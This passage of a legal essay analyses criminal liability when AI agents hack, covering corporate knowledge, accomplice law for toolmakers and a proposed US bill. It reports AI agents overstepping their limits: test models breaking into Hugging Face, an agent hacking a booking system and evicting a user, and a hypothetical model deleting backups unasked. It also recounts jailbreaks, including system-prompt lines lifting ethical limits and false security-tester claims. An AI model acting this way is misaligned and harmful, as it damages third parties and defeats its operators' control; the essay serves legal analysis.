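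Under either version, the staff on call in June would be too junior. The head of a large research division would probably count as a senior manager, but the company would be liable only if the warnings had reached him and he had then committed an offence. This gives companies a perverse incentive, because a laboratory is safer from prosecution if its engineers keep bad news from senior managers. The rule on wilful blindness limits the advantage, since a court may treat a manager who tells his engineers not to report break-ins as knowing about them.

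The disputed American idea of collective knowledge would remove that incentive. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals. The First Circuit, a federal appeals court, approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. Jurors could therefore add one employee's knowledge of the withdrawals to another's knowledge of the reporting rules.

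Other courts have been sceptical. In *United States v. Philip Morris* (2009), a civil fraud case against cigarette makers, the federal appeals court in Washington said that corporate intent "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees". There is good reason to treat intent differently from knowledge. Facts can be added together, because a company that holds two documents has the information in both. It is much less clear how several people's harmless intentions could add up to a corporate intent to commit a crime.

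Applied to OpenAI, collective knowledge would combine what the team saw in May, the alert in June and the testers' understanding that the models were skilled hackers with reduced safeguards. Together, these amount to awareness of a serious risk, but not a plan to enter Hugging Face, because no employee had one. California also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents were already misusing other companies' resources. Only signs that somebody noticed would add to what the company knew, so a prosecutor would have to identify those, which may take time. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the allegation that OpenAI had handed over only public information and a few dozen redacted external communications in the state's investigation.

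The three approaches would produce different results if the facts were worse. Suppose a laboratory has run the same test five times, and each time its agents broke into outside companies. The head of research reads about all five break-ins and orders a sixth run with no changes, because she wants the score before a product launch. An English jury could find that she intended the next break-in, since she realised it was virtually certain. If the senior-manager rule covers the offence, the company would be guilty too. An American prosecutor could easily attribute her state of mind to the company, but would have to persuade the court that being nearly certain of the break-in counts as acting "intentionally".

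Suppose that only an engineer has read about the five break-ins and knows what a sixth run will do, and the head of research orders that run without knowing about them. An American company might be guilty through the engineer if he started the run. If he did nothing, prosecutors would need the doctrine of collective knowledge to combine what he knew with her order. In England the company would probably not be guilty at all.

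### When the model commits a different crime

A director with a criminal plan is in a worse position than OpenAI's staff because she intended a crime. It is harder to decide whether she is also responsible when the model commits another crime she didn't plan. Courts have often faced this question when people commit crimes together and one goes further than the other planned.

In *R v Jogee* (2016), Ameen Jogee stood outside a house in Leicester with a bottle and encouraged his friend Mohammed Hirsi, who fatally stabbed a man inside. The trial judge told the jury to convict Jogee of murder if he had realised that Hirsi might use a knife with intent to cause serious harm. The UK Supreme Court held that this direction was wrong. Jogee had to intend to encourage or assist Hirsi to commit the crime with the intent that murder requires, and his foresight was only evidence that he did. At a retrial,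 a jury convicted him of manslaughter.

The intention can be conditional. Bank robbers may hope that nobody resists, but if they have agreed to shoot anyone who does, they intend the shooting. The Court also accepted that an act nobody in the defendant's position could have contemplated might be extreme enough to relegate his own part "to history".

Many American states have a harsher rule, under which someone who helps with one crime is also guilty of any further crime that is its natural and probable consequence. In *People v. Luparello* (1986), a California man looking for a former lover asked friends to get her address from someone who might know it, saying he wanted the information "at any cost". They shot the man dead, although this made it impossible to get the address from him. An appeals court upheld Luparello's murder conviction because a killing was a foreseeable result of what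 he had started. The prosecution did not have to prove that he wanted anyone to die. California's legislature barred murder convictions under this rule in 2018, and the *Model Penal Code* had rejected the rule long before.

Under *Pinkerton*, conspirators are liable for foreseeable offences that any of them commits to further their plan. The case concerned two brothers who evaded taxes on whiskey. Daniel Pinkerton was guilty even of offences that his brother Walter committed while Daniel was in prison. Unlike *Luparello*, *Pinkerton* requires an agreement, but under both a person can be guilty of an offence that he did not intend.

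All three rules were made for cases where a human partner is guilty. Under *Jogee* and the natural-and-probable-consequences rule, the defendant shares responsibility for another person's offence, and *Pinkerton* attributes one conspirator's offence to another. When a model does the further act, nobody else has committed an offence for which the director could share responsibility, even if the director has human co-conspirators. If four operators agree to steal data and their model unexpectedly destroys a hospital's records, *Pinkerton* can make all four guilty of the destruction only if one of them is already guilty of it.

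None of the three rules could apply to OpenAI's staff, because they had not joined a crime. Hallevy's natural-and-probable-consequence model would extend the American idea to a director whose AI model goes further than she planned. That would remove the advantage of using an AI model instead of a person, but it would also widen the use of a rule that convicts people of intentional crimes for being careless. The director can be charged with the further act directly, so it is better to start with what she intended or knew.

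### The copied records and the deleted backups

Suppose the freight-company director approves an instruction to copy the customer database. Copying requires temporary space on the company's server, but the disk is almost full, so the model deletes three months of backups to make room and then finishes copying. The director had never thought about backups.

If she had hired a human hacker who did the same thing, he would be guilty of intentionally destroying the data. Under *Jogee*, she would not share that guilt, because she had not intended to encourage the destruction. In a state with the natural-and-probable-consequences rule, a jury could convict her if the deletion was a foreseeable result of a large data theft. *Pinkerton* could also support a conviction, since the two had agreed on the theft and the deletion helped them carry it out. It would be a weaker basis if the hacker had deleted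 the backups out of spite after copying the records, because the deletion would not have furthered their plan.

These routes to conviction are unavailable with the model, but the American hacking statute has another. It punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and thereby causes damage and loss, even if they were not reckless about the damage. The director intended the access, and the deletion resulted from it, so she is guilty of this offence. For a first offender, it is a misdemeanour with a maximum sentence of one year in prison. The offence would not apply to OpenAI, which did not intend the access.

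Under England's Computer Misuse Act, the offence that covers damage requires at least recklessness about that damage. If she never thought of it, she is guilty of unauthorised access but not of the damage offence.

Small changes in the facts would make her more guilty. If the plan she approved had included the words "free disk space as needed" and she had wondered what the model might delete, she would probably have been reckless. The damage could then be a felony in the United States, for example if it cost the company at least $5,000. If the plan she approved had named the backup folder, she would have intended the deletion or known that it would happen. If she had told the model to leave the company with no way of checking what was missing, she would have intended the deletion even without mentioning backups.

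She might instead learn about the deletion from the model's log the next morning and be delighted, because the company can no longer tell which records she has. Being delighted afterward does not make her guilty of intentionally destroying the backups. But suppose that evening she gives the model the same instruction against a second freight company, having read that its disk is also nearly full. If the model deletes those backups too, she will find it very hard to claim she hadn't thought about them.

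## Tornado Cash and Alien Chat: when software makers answer for users' crimes

The freight-company director is guilty of breaking into the servers, so someone else could be an accomplice to that offence. The developer is the obvious candidate because it supplied the model that carried out the break-in. The model's lack of guilt does not protect the developer, since the offence is the director's. Prosecutors would have to prove the developer's state of mind, and much of the law on how to do so comes from cases about sellers of guns, coal and morphine.

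### What a supplier has to intend

According to Just Security, a person is an accomplice under US federal law only if they take an active step to further the crime, with the purpose of seeing it succeed. The main modern decision is *Rosemond v. United States* (2014). Justus Rosemond went with two other people to sell a pound of marijuana. A buyer grabbed the drugs and ran, and someone from Rosemond's group fired at him. Prosecutors argued that Rosemond was guilty of using a gun in a drug deal even if he had only helped the person who fired it. The Supreme Court held that his intent had to cover the whole offence, including the gun, so he had to have known about the gun while he could still walk away. The trial judge had not told the jury this, so the Court sent the case back.

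Timing would matter in the same way for a developer. If its staff learn about the theft of the customer records a week later, they did not intend to help with it. If they learn while the model is still copying the records, they can stop it, and what they do next is evidence of what they want.

Rosemond, however, took part in the drug deal himself. The Court said it was not deciding about someone whose help is incidental, such as a gun-shop owner who knows that a customer is a criminal but does not care how he uses the gun. A developer's position is much closer to the shop owner's.

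Judges have long disagreed about such sellers. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), a man sold counterfeit notes to a buyer, who resold them to someone else. Judge Learned Hand held that the first seller was not an accomplice to the last buyer's possession of the notes, because a helper must want the venture to succeed and this seller had no stake in it. Two years later, in *Backun v. United States*, another federal appeals court thought knowledge could be enough. It said a man who sells a gun knowing that the buyer plans a murder could hardly escape conviction by showing that he charged full price.

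Hand's view has generally prevailed in federal courts. Its main advantage is that sellers do not have to investigate their customers or turn away anyone who looks suspicious. The argument for the other view is that a seller who knows about a planned murder can avoid helping with it by giving up one sale. New York compromises with a separate, less serious offence called criminal facilitation. A person commits it if he thinks he is probably helping someone who intends to commit a crime, and that person then uses the help to commit a felony.

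English law is stricter with sellers. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge operator told a lorry driver that his load of coal was over the legal limit. The driver said he would take the risk, and the operator gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court upheld the Coal Board's conviction as an accomplice to driving an overloaded lorry, although the Board gained nothing from the offence. Justice Devlin said that a man who knowingly sells a gun for a murder can be guilty even if he cares only about the profit.

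Under English law, a seller is not guilty merely because he knows that some of his customers are criminals. In *R v Bainbridge* (1960), a man had bought cutting equipment that thieves later used to break into a bank. The court said he had to have known that the thieves intended a crime of this type. Suspecting some illegal plan was not enough, but he did not need to know which bank they would choose.

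### Why two civil rulings matter

The Supreme Court has since decided two civil cases about companies whose products criminals used. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They argued that the companies had helped Islamic State by letting its supporters use their platforms and recommending its material to users. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew in general that Islamic State used their services, but they treated its supporters like any other users, and their recommendation software worked the same way for all content. According to Just Security, the Court required "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing".

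In *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025), Mexico accused American gun makers of supplying dealers they knew were selling guns illegally to traffickers. A federal statute protects gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their guns, but not if they knowingly broke the law themselves, for example by helping a dealer make an illegal sale. The Supreme Court unanimously held that Mexico had not plausibly alleged such help. Mexico had not tied the makers to any particular illegal sale, and the makers mostly sold to wholesalers and did not favour the dishonest dealers who bought from them.

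These rulings matter in criminal cases because the Court took its test from the criminal law of complicity. In the Mexican case, it had to decide whether the makers had aided a federal crime. Civil claimants only have to prove that their version is more likely than not, so if a company's conduct would not make it an accomplice under this test in a civil case, prosecutors could hardly prove beyond reasonable doubt that it was one. But a developer that loses a civil case may still be innocent of any crime.

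Neither ruling gives developers complete protection. The companies knew only that some of their customers, or their customers' customers, were criminals. The hypothetical gun-shop owner in *Rosemond* knows that a particular buyer is a criminal, and whether he would be liable still seems to be an open question. The Court also suggested in *Taamneh* that the result might differ if a company provided its service in an unusual way or sold something especially dangerous.

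In *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld a drug company's conviction for conspiring with a small-town doctor who bought its morphine by post. The company offered discounts for bulk orders, and the doctor bought far more than his patients could have needed. A model that can break into well-defended networks is more like morphine than like a social network, at least if the developer sells it without asking who the buyer is.

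### Two companies that received warnings

Just Security compares two prosecutions to show when ordinary business becomes help with a crime. In 2018 the Justice Department seized Backpage, a classified advertising website, and charged seven people involved in running it with promoting prostitution and other offences. Its staff had removed explicit offers of sex for money from advertisements before publishing the edited versions. They had coached advertisers on getting past the site's rules and limited how many reports of child exploitation they sent to the national centre that collects them. Two executives pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted three others in 2023, though not on every charge.

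Prosecutors charged the delivery company FedEx in 2014 with carrying drugs for online pharmacies that sold them without proper prescriptions. They alleged that federal agencies and Congress had repeatedly warned FedEx, and that it kept some pharmacies as customers even after their operators were arrested. UPS had settled similar allegations for $40 million. FedEx went to trial, and the government dropped the case after four days. The government gave no reason, but the judge had asked to hear from two drug-enforcement agents who had dealt with FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop.

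Just Security finds three differences between the Backpage and FedEx cases. Backpage gave detailed help with the illegal part of the transaction, gave it to people who had no lawful use for it, and built its business around them. FedEx carried the pharmacies' parcels as it carried everyone else's. By this comparison, a developer that sells the freight-company director the same access it sells everyone else is like FedEx. It would be much closer to Backpage if its support staff told her how to reword requests the model had refused so that it would accept them.

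The comparison is imperfect because the FedEx case ended without a ruling on whether the company's conduct was criminal. The case is better evidence of how hard such cases are to prosecute than of what the law allows.

### Tornado Cash

Cryptocurrency payments are recorded on a ledger that anyone can read, so a thief's payments are easy to follow. Tornado Cash is software that hides the link between deposits and withdrawals. Users pay fixed amounts into a shared pool, and each later withdraws the same amount to a new address by supplying a mathematical proof, which shows that they made one of the deposits but not which one. People might use it lawfully to hide their savings from strangers or give money to a cause their government dislikes. Hackers also used it, including the Lazarus Group, which works for North Korea.

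In August 2023, federal prosecutors in New York charged two founders of Tornado Cash, Roman Storm and Roman Semenov, with three counts of conspiracy: to launder money, to violate sanctions on North Korea, and to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. They alleged that the service had handled more than $1 billion in criminal proceeds, including hundreds of millions for the Lazarus Group. Only Storm stood trial, because Semenov was outside the United States.

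Both sides agreed that criminals had used the service, so much of the dispute was about control. Storm's lawyers stressed that the pools ran on self-executing programs, which the founders had made permanent in 2020, and that nobody at Tornado Cash held users' money or could block a withdrawal. Prosecutors answered that Storm and his partners still ran the website most people used to reach the pools, and had built a network of helpers who processed withdrawals for a fee. They argued that the founders could have screened users there. The founders did add a filter in 2022 that blocked sanctioned addresses, but a thief could avoid it by first moving the money to a new address.

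To show that the founders knew thieves were using Tornado Cash, prosecutors relied on the founders' private messages and on requests for help from victims of thefts. Storm's lawyers said that knowing about the thieves was different from agreeing to help them. They argued that he had built a tool for privacy and that the hackers' use of it damaged the project.

On 6 August 2025 the jury convicted Storm of the unlicensed-business conspiracy and could not agree on the other two charges. The conviction carries a maximum of five years in prison, compared with twenty for each of the other charges. Before the trial, prosecutors had narrowed the unlicensed-business charge so that it no longer depended on a missing licence. It instead relied on a part of the statute that covers transmitting money that the defendant knows comes from crime, or that somebody intends to use for crime. A person can knowingly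 transmit money that comes from crime without wanting any theft to succeed. The verdict does not show how individual jurors reasoned, but it fits the view that knowledge is easier to prove than a shared purpose.

Storm asked the judge to set the conviction aside, and in March 2026 prosecutors asked for a second trial on the two undecided charges. Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, had said in a speech that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime". He added, according to Just Security, that developers of neutral tools should generally not answer for other people's misuse of them. The speech described whom prosecutors will choose to charge. It did not settle when a tool stops being neutral, which is the question in Storm's case.

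In May 2024, a Dutch court reached a harsher result, sentencing another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. The court treated what the software did with stolen money as his own conduct, because he and his partners had designed it to work that way. The court did not excuse them for being unable to stop it, because they had chosen to build something nobody could stop. Pertsev appealed.

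Most AI developers could not use Storm's argument about control. A company that runs a model on its own computers processes every request itself and can close an account in seconds. The argument better fits a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download, because that developer has no more control over the copies than Storm had over the pools. A court that followed the Dutch reasoning would still look at what the developer knew when it published the model.

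### Alien Chat

The developers of Alien Chat, a Chinese app, argued unsuccessfully that their users were responsible. The app let people talk to AI characters for companionship and emotional support. Its developers connected it to foreign language models and put it in app stores in June 2023. Police arrested two of the developers in April 2024 after a user complained. By then, the app had about 116,000 registered users. About 24,000 of them had paid a total of more than 3.6 million yuan (about $500,000), according to the Yangtse Evening Post (扬子晚报) report *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026).

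Police examined 12,495 chats from 150 randomly chosen paying users and classified 3,618 of the chats, or 29 percent, as obscene. Those 3,618 chats came from 141 of the 150 users. In September 2025 a district court in Shanghai convicted both men of making obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

The main evidence of intent was the system prompt, the standing instructions an app's developer gives a model. Zhang (2026), in *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial*, reports that the court relied on phrases such as "explicit sexual content is allowed" and one saying the model could be "unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The court concluded that the developers used these instructions to bypass the models' built-in limits. It also found that their review system checked the characters' background stories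 but not the characters' conversations with users.

A defence lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, said his client had edited the prompt only to make the characters livelier and better at meeting users' emotional needs. That is hard to reconcile with a line Zhou himself disclosed, which stated that "explicit sexual content" was "expected", according to the South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026). A developer who tells the model to expect such content has planned for it, whereas one who merely allows it may not care whether users ask for it. The line would therefore also be strong evidence of purpose, the stricter American test.

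Zhou had a better argument about causation. He said the foreign models tended to produce sexual replies anyway, and he asked for an experiment to test whether the same prompt would necessarily lead to obscene content. If the models had behaved the same way without the prompt, the prompt would not have caused the chats. But his experiment sets too high a standard, because an instruction can cause a result without guaranteeing it. It would be more useful to run the same conversations with and without the disputed lines and compare how often the replies were obscene.

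The defence also blamed the users. Some of them testified that they had steered the characters towards sex, and Zhou pointed out that nobody else saw the conversations. Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, argued in the Beijing News that the developers had provided a tool and at most helped users to generate the content, so it was questionable to punish the developers when nobody had charged the users.

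Yan's objection would be strong if the developers had been convicted as accomplices. The offence requires a profit motive, and the users were paying, not earning, so there may have been no guilty principal to help. The trial court avoided this problem by treating the developers as the makers of the material. It reasoned that they had played the decisive part in producing the material, and cited regulations that hold companies offering generative AI responsible for its output as producers. The regulations are weaker support than the prompt, because a rule about who must answer for content does not prove that a particular person intended it.

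The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court adjourned the first appeal hearing in January 2026 to consider calling technical experts, and held a second in May. On 3 December 2026 it left both sentences unchanged but altered the offence to making and disseminating obscene material for profit. *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判*, a Beijing News report (刘, 2026), traces how the alleged offence had already changed for one of the men. Police detained him on suspicion of making obscene material. The prosecutors who approved his arrest added disseminating it, but those who brought the case to trial charged only dissemination. The trial court then convicted him only of making obscene material.

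This history suggests that the officials were more confident that the developers had committed a crime than they were about which crime it was. The final wording is hard to reconcile with the trial court's view that private chats lacked the features of dissemination. One possible explanation is that delivering obscene replies to thousands of separate customers counts as disseminating them, even if no customer sees another customer's replies.

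A second Chinese case has clearer reasoning. The Legal Daily (法治日报) report *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) describes six people whom a court in Yuyao, in eastern China, sentenced to terms of three years and one month to three years and ten months. Their leader, Zheng, a former AI programmer at a large games company, decided to build a sex chatbot after seeing a foreign one. The group got past a model's safety limits, wrote characters that steered conversations towards sex, and added a function for making images. The chatbot produced more than 370,000 still images but earned only $24,000. Officials judged more than 9,000 of a random sample of 12,500 images to be obscene.

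These defendants also said that users had chosen the characters and typed the instructions. The court answered that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had real control over what the model produced. Judge Zhu Zhanglin said that "technological neutrality" was not a defense. But she also said that courts should discount the huge numbers that automatic production generates, and distinguish images made on request from images spread to the public. None of the six appealed.

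Many countries would not punish adults for private sexual conversations with a chatbot, so the Chinese cases are relevant elsewhere mainly for the courts' reasoning about control. The company that made the underlying model was not a defendant in either case. The courts blamed the people who had defeated the model's safety limits. The director did this in the freight-company case, so the same reasoning weighs against holding the developer responsible.

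### Offences aimed at toolmakers

Legislatures can also make supplying a tool a crime in itself, so that prosecutors need not prove that the supplier was an accomplice to a user's crime. Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires member countries to do this for hacking tools. It covers making, selling or distributing a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as unauthorised access, if the supplier intends that someone use it to commit such an offence. The article excludes tools for authorised testing and allows countries to opt out of parts of it.

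The word "primarily" protects most general-purpose software. A model that writes business letters, fixes code and can also find security flaws is not primarily a hacking tool, even if it is very good at finding them. Germany's version of the offence worried security professionals because they use many of the same programs as criminals. In 2009 the Federal Constitutional Court explained that a program is covered only if its maker intended it for crime, not merely because it is suitable for crime.

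Under section 3A of the UK Computer Misuse Act, it is an offence to make or supply an article, including a program, intending it to be used for hacking. The section goes further than the treaty by also making it an offence to supply an article "believing that it is likely to be used" for hacking, even if the supplier would prefer that it were not. The maximum sentence is two years.

This is more sensibly read as requiring the supplier to believe that the particular article it supplies is likely to be misused, which is not true of an ordinary subscription. Read literally, it could cover any successful developer, because a company with ten million customers knows that somebody will use its model to break into a computer. Guidance for prosecutors in England also supports the narrower reading, because under it they should consider whether the maker designed the article for crime and whether many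 people use it lawfully.

A developer might also argue that it supplies no article, because the model stays on its own computers and customers only send it requests. Adam Mudd's case suggests that this argument is weak. As a teenager, Mudd created Titanium Stresser, an online service whose customers paid to knock websites offline. They used it for more than 1.7 million attacks. In 2016 Mudd pleaded guilty to offences including one under section 3A, so no court had to decide whether access to a service counts as an article.

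The UK's Crime and Policing Bill also proposed a more specific offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool "made or adapted" to create sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. Prosecutors would not need to find an image made with the tool. The definition covers a copy of a general image model that someone has retrained on abuse images, but not a general model that someone manages to misuse. The government later added a way to authorise developers and child-protection groups to test whether models can produce such images, because the testing could otherwise be an offence.

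### Three developers

The developer of the model the freight-company director used is the easiest to judge. It trained the model to refuse criminal work and watches for misuse, and her story about a security contract deceived both the developer and the model. The developer did not know about the theft, so it is not an accomplice under the American or the English test. Its model is not primarily a hacking tool. If the developer closes her account and warns the freight company when it discovers the truth, as Anthropic did after the 2025 espionage campaign, prosecutors will have even less reason to suspect that it wanted the crime to succeed.

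On Monday the freight company sends the second developer server logs and the real manager's statement that he never signed the contract. One of the developer's investigators checks the account and confirms that the model is copying customer records. The head of sales reads his report but decides to keep the account open until Friday because the director spends $40,000 a month.

In England, this looks like the weighbridge case, because the head of sales knows the type of crime and the victim, and lets the company keep supplying what the director needs. The result would be the same under Washington State's rule that knowledge is enough. New York's facilitation offence might also fit, if the theft is a felony there.

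The outcome under federal law is less certain. The head of sales wants the monthly fee, which the developer would earn whether or not the director found anything worth stealing. His lawyer would say that he treated the director like any other customer, as FedEx did. Prosecutors would answer that nobody in the *Taamneh* or *Smith & Wesson* cases had identified a particular crime in progress and then kept carrying it out. From Monday on, the developer's own computers are doing the copying. Prosecutors would have a much stronger case if he had also raised her usage limits or told her which words triggered the company's alarms.

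A complaint alone would not have given him this knowledge. A developer may receive thousands of complaints a day, and a competitor could invent one to get a rival's account closed. But telling the investigator not to open the logs could have made him wilfully blind. His decision would also be judged differently if police had asked him to leave the account open until they could trace the director.

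The third developer downloads a free model, trains it until it no longer refuses anything, and adds a collection of stolen passwords. He sells access on a forum for criminals, promising that the model can empty a company's database overnight. Products like this already exist. In 2023 a seller on a hackers' forum advertised a model called WormGPT as an alternative to models with the usual limits.

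He is guilty under section 3A when he offers it for sale, before any customer has used it. He would also be an accomplice to his customers' intrusions, since his advertisement shows that he wanted them to succeed. A "for educational purposes only" notice on his website would not help him, just as the false contract did not help the director. The offence depends more on his purpose than on what the model can do, so a security company could sell a model with the same abilities to testers whose contracts it had checked and commit no crime.

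### Criminal inquiries into large developers

Prosecutors have begun to investigate major AI companies over what their users did. In April 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a criminal investigation into OpenAI over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. He said the accused gunman had asked ChatGPT about weapons, ammunition, and when and where he would find the most people on campus. In Uthmeier's view, a person who had given those answers would face a murder charge. OpenAI said ChatGPT had given factual information available elsewhere and had not encouraged violence.

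This comparison, like Ohm's with an employee, leaves out what the people at the company knew. A human adviser would be guilty of murder only if he knew what the gunman was planning or wanted it to happen. Nobody at OpenAI had an accomplice's state of mind unless an employee read and understood the conversations before the shooting.

In early 2026, French prosecutors extended an existing investigation into Elon Musk's platform X to sexual images that users had made with its chatbot, Grok, and police searched X's offices in Paris. The suspected offences include complicity in distributing sexual images of children. The University of Passau's *Who bears responsibility for AI-generated child pornography?* describes users flooding the platform for weeks with images of real people digitally undressed, some of them minors. A Passau research team led by the computer scientist Steffen Herbold concluded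 that German law also allows the prosecution of technology companies that tolerate such abuse.

Tolerance is easier to prove in such a case than in Florida's. Many of the images appeared publicly on the company's own platform, so its staff would almost certainly have noticed them before long. A prosecutor would want to know when they learned that some of the images showed children, and how long they left the function running afterwards.

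If accomplice liability fails, prosecutors could still argue that a developer's own recklessness caused a death. Just Security discusses two American cases that show the range of outcomes. In one, Indiana charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a fire in a Pinto, a car whose fuel tank was vulnerable in collisions. The prosecution argued that executives had known about the danger and accepted it to save money, but the jury acquitted the company.

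In *People v. Knoller* (2007), a San Francisco woman's two large dogs killed a neighbour. The dogs had threatened people or other dogs or got out of control about 30 times before, and she had ignored advice to muzzle them. The California Supreme Court held that she could be guilty of murder if she had known her conduct endangered someone's life, even if she did not think death was highly probable.

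A developer would be closer to Knoller than to Ford if it had received repeated warnings that its model was helping people plan shootings, had a workable way to detect those conversations, and had decided not to use it. Florida's prosecutors would need to prove that kind of history and also that the answers made a difference, which would be difficult if the gunman could have found the same facts on a university website.

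## The proposed AI Agent Accountability Act and the duties of developers

Under current US law, a developer whose model breaks into a computer is guilty of hacking only if somebody at the company intended the access. On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced a bill that would apparently let prosecutors convict some developers without proving that intent. Their AI Agent Accountability Act would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act to cover the companies that build AI agents and the people who run them, whom the bill calls operators. The senators were responding to the Hugging Face intrusion and similar disclosures.

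### What the bill would change

*美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Chinese-language digest of wire reports, is the most detailed public summary of the Act. According to this summary, a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

Almost every major developer would meet the second condition, because these companies test their models' hacking skills and often publish the results. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, which is a question of negligence. But two days before the announcement, Hawley had described the bill as making companies liable for reckless design, according to Roll Call. Recklessness would be harder to prove. If a developer's filter failed on requests in Portuguese and nobody at the company had thought to check,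 the developer might be negligent but would not be reckless.

The rule for operators is harder to interpret. In 葉's summary, it covers an operator who knows that the agent will "recklessly" cause damage or loss by hacking. The recklessness presumably has to be the operator's, not the model's. The rule may cover operators who knowingly run an agent and are reckless about the harm, which would match Hawley's earlier promise to cover reckless deployment. If operators must instead know that harm will follow, the rule would cover far fewer people. The owner of the hotel-booking site suspected that his agent was breaking in but took no step to avoid finding out, so he would be guilty only under the first reading.

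OpenAI was both the developer and the operator in the Hugging Face intrusion. The bill would help prosecutors in a similar case only if it removed the requirement that somebody intended the access. The summary suggests it would, but this depends on the exact wording. Prosecutors could not use a new offence against OpenAI for the July intrusion, because the US Constitution prohibits retroactive criminal laws.

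The bill would also let the US Attorney General and state attorneys general act against operators and developers who commit, attempt or conspire to commit hacking offences. State attorneys general often bring civil suits under federal statutes, but the Justice Department normally handles federal prosecutions, so giving states a criminal role would be unusual. Covering attempt and conspiracy would add little against a merely careless developer, since both require intent.

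The hacking statute lets victims sue a person who violates it, but in 2001 Congress barred suits under it for the negligent design of software. The bill would reverse that choice by allowing prosecutors to charge a company for a kind of carelessness for which victims cannot now even sue under the statute.

Reports differ on whether the senators have introduced the bill. Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says they announced it. LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, writes that they announced plans to introduce it, while Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they had already introduced it. No committee seems to have voted on it by early December. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the senators will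 have to reintroduce it.

The proposed act also lacks obvious support from Hawley's own party. At a hearing the day before the announcement, other Republicans mostly stressed the need to compete with China. The White House wants to rely on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe, according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### A deceived model and a known lie

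The freight-company director would be an operator under the bill, but she is already guilty under the existing statute. The bill might simplify her case because, according to Hawley, it would clarify that criminal hacking penalties apply to users who deploy an agent to commit crimes. Her lawyer would then have less room to argue that the model, rather than she, gained access.

The bill could have a larger effect on users who have no criminal plan. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an Australian who asked his agent to get him into a sold-out fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another person from the class. If he never imagined that the agent would do this, he is not guilty of intentional access or reckless. If the agent had done the same the week before and he used it again, a prosecutor would have a reasonable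 case under the broader reading of the bill.

Suppose the developer of the director's model required evidence of permission before letting the model attack a real company, and the director supplied a convincing forged contract. Suppose the developer also monitored her account and closed it when the activity looked suspicious. The developer knew the model could hack, but its safeguards were probably reasonable even though they failed, just as a bank that checks signatures properly is not negligent merely because one good forgery gets through.

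A second developer's model starts the attack as soon as she falsely claims to be a security tester. The operators of the 2025 espionage campaign told the same lie, and Anthropic published an account of it that November. A developer whose model still accepts that claim without evidence a year later would struggle to argue that the deception was unforeseeable.

The developer could have taken several precautions, such as having the model ask the user to have a code placed on the target's website, as some online services do to check that a customer controls a site. A real tester's client could do this in a few minutes, but the director could not do it without first breaking in. The check would not suit every system, and it would slow honest testers down. But the developer would need a better reason for not using it than that its competitors had no such check either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932),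 a civil case, Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners liable for losing barges in a storm because their tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but Hand thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution.

A developer whose safeguards usually work would be harder to judge. Suppose the safeguards stop 99 percent of people who falsely claim to be testers. If 10,000 people try, 100 succeed, and the freight company is one of their victims. A jury would hear in detail about that one failure and might give too little weight to the 9,900 refusals. The published summary of the bill does not specify a success rate or list required safeguards, so developers would not know in advance how much protection was enough. Congress could reduce this problem by having an expert agency set standards and by protecting companies that met them.

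*Florida AG Proposes Criminal Liability for AI Chatbots That Aid Crimes* (Nair, 2026) reports that Florida's attorney general proposed in September to hold companies criminally and civilly liable if they fail to fix known loopholes in their systems. The article appears to be machine-written, so its details need confirmation. Such a rule would give developers clearer notice, but it might also discourage them from looking for loopholes.

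### Whether negligence should be a crime

Supporters of criminal liability mainly argue that it would change how companies behave. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that several senators want both civil and criminal liability to give companies more incentive to prevent attacks. Murphy said that executives could go to prison. Prison would punish executives personally, unlike a fine, which a large company can treat as a business expense and pass on to shareholders.

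In *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Tucker (2026) reports that Jack Nelson, a security executive and lawyer at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to a tiger owner who leaves the cage unlocked, not wanting the tiger to hurt anyone but knowing that it could. Nelson was not sure that AI models are quite like unlocked tigers. The comparison fits the Hugging Face intrusion better than the freight-company case, which is more like a visitor using forged papers to persuade the keeper to open the cage. Whether the keeper was careless would then depend on how well he checked the papers.

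A negligence rule would also give companies less reason to keep warnings from senior managers, because a company that should have known would gain little protection from not knowing. Prosecutors would not have to find one employee who knew everything.

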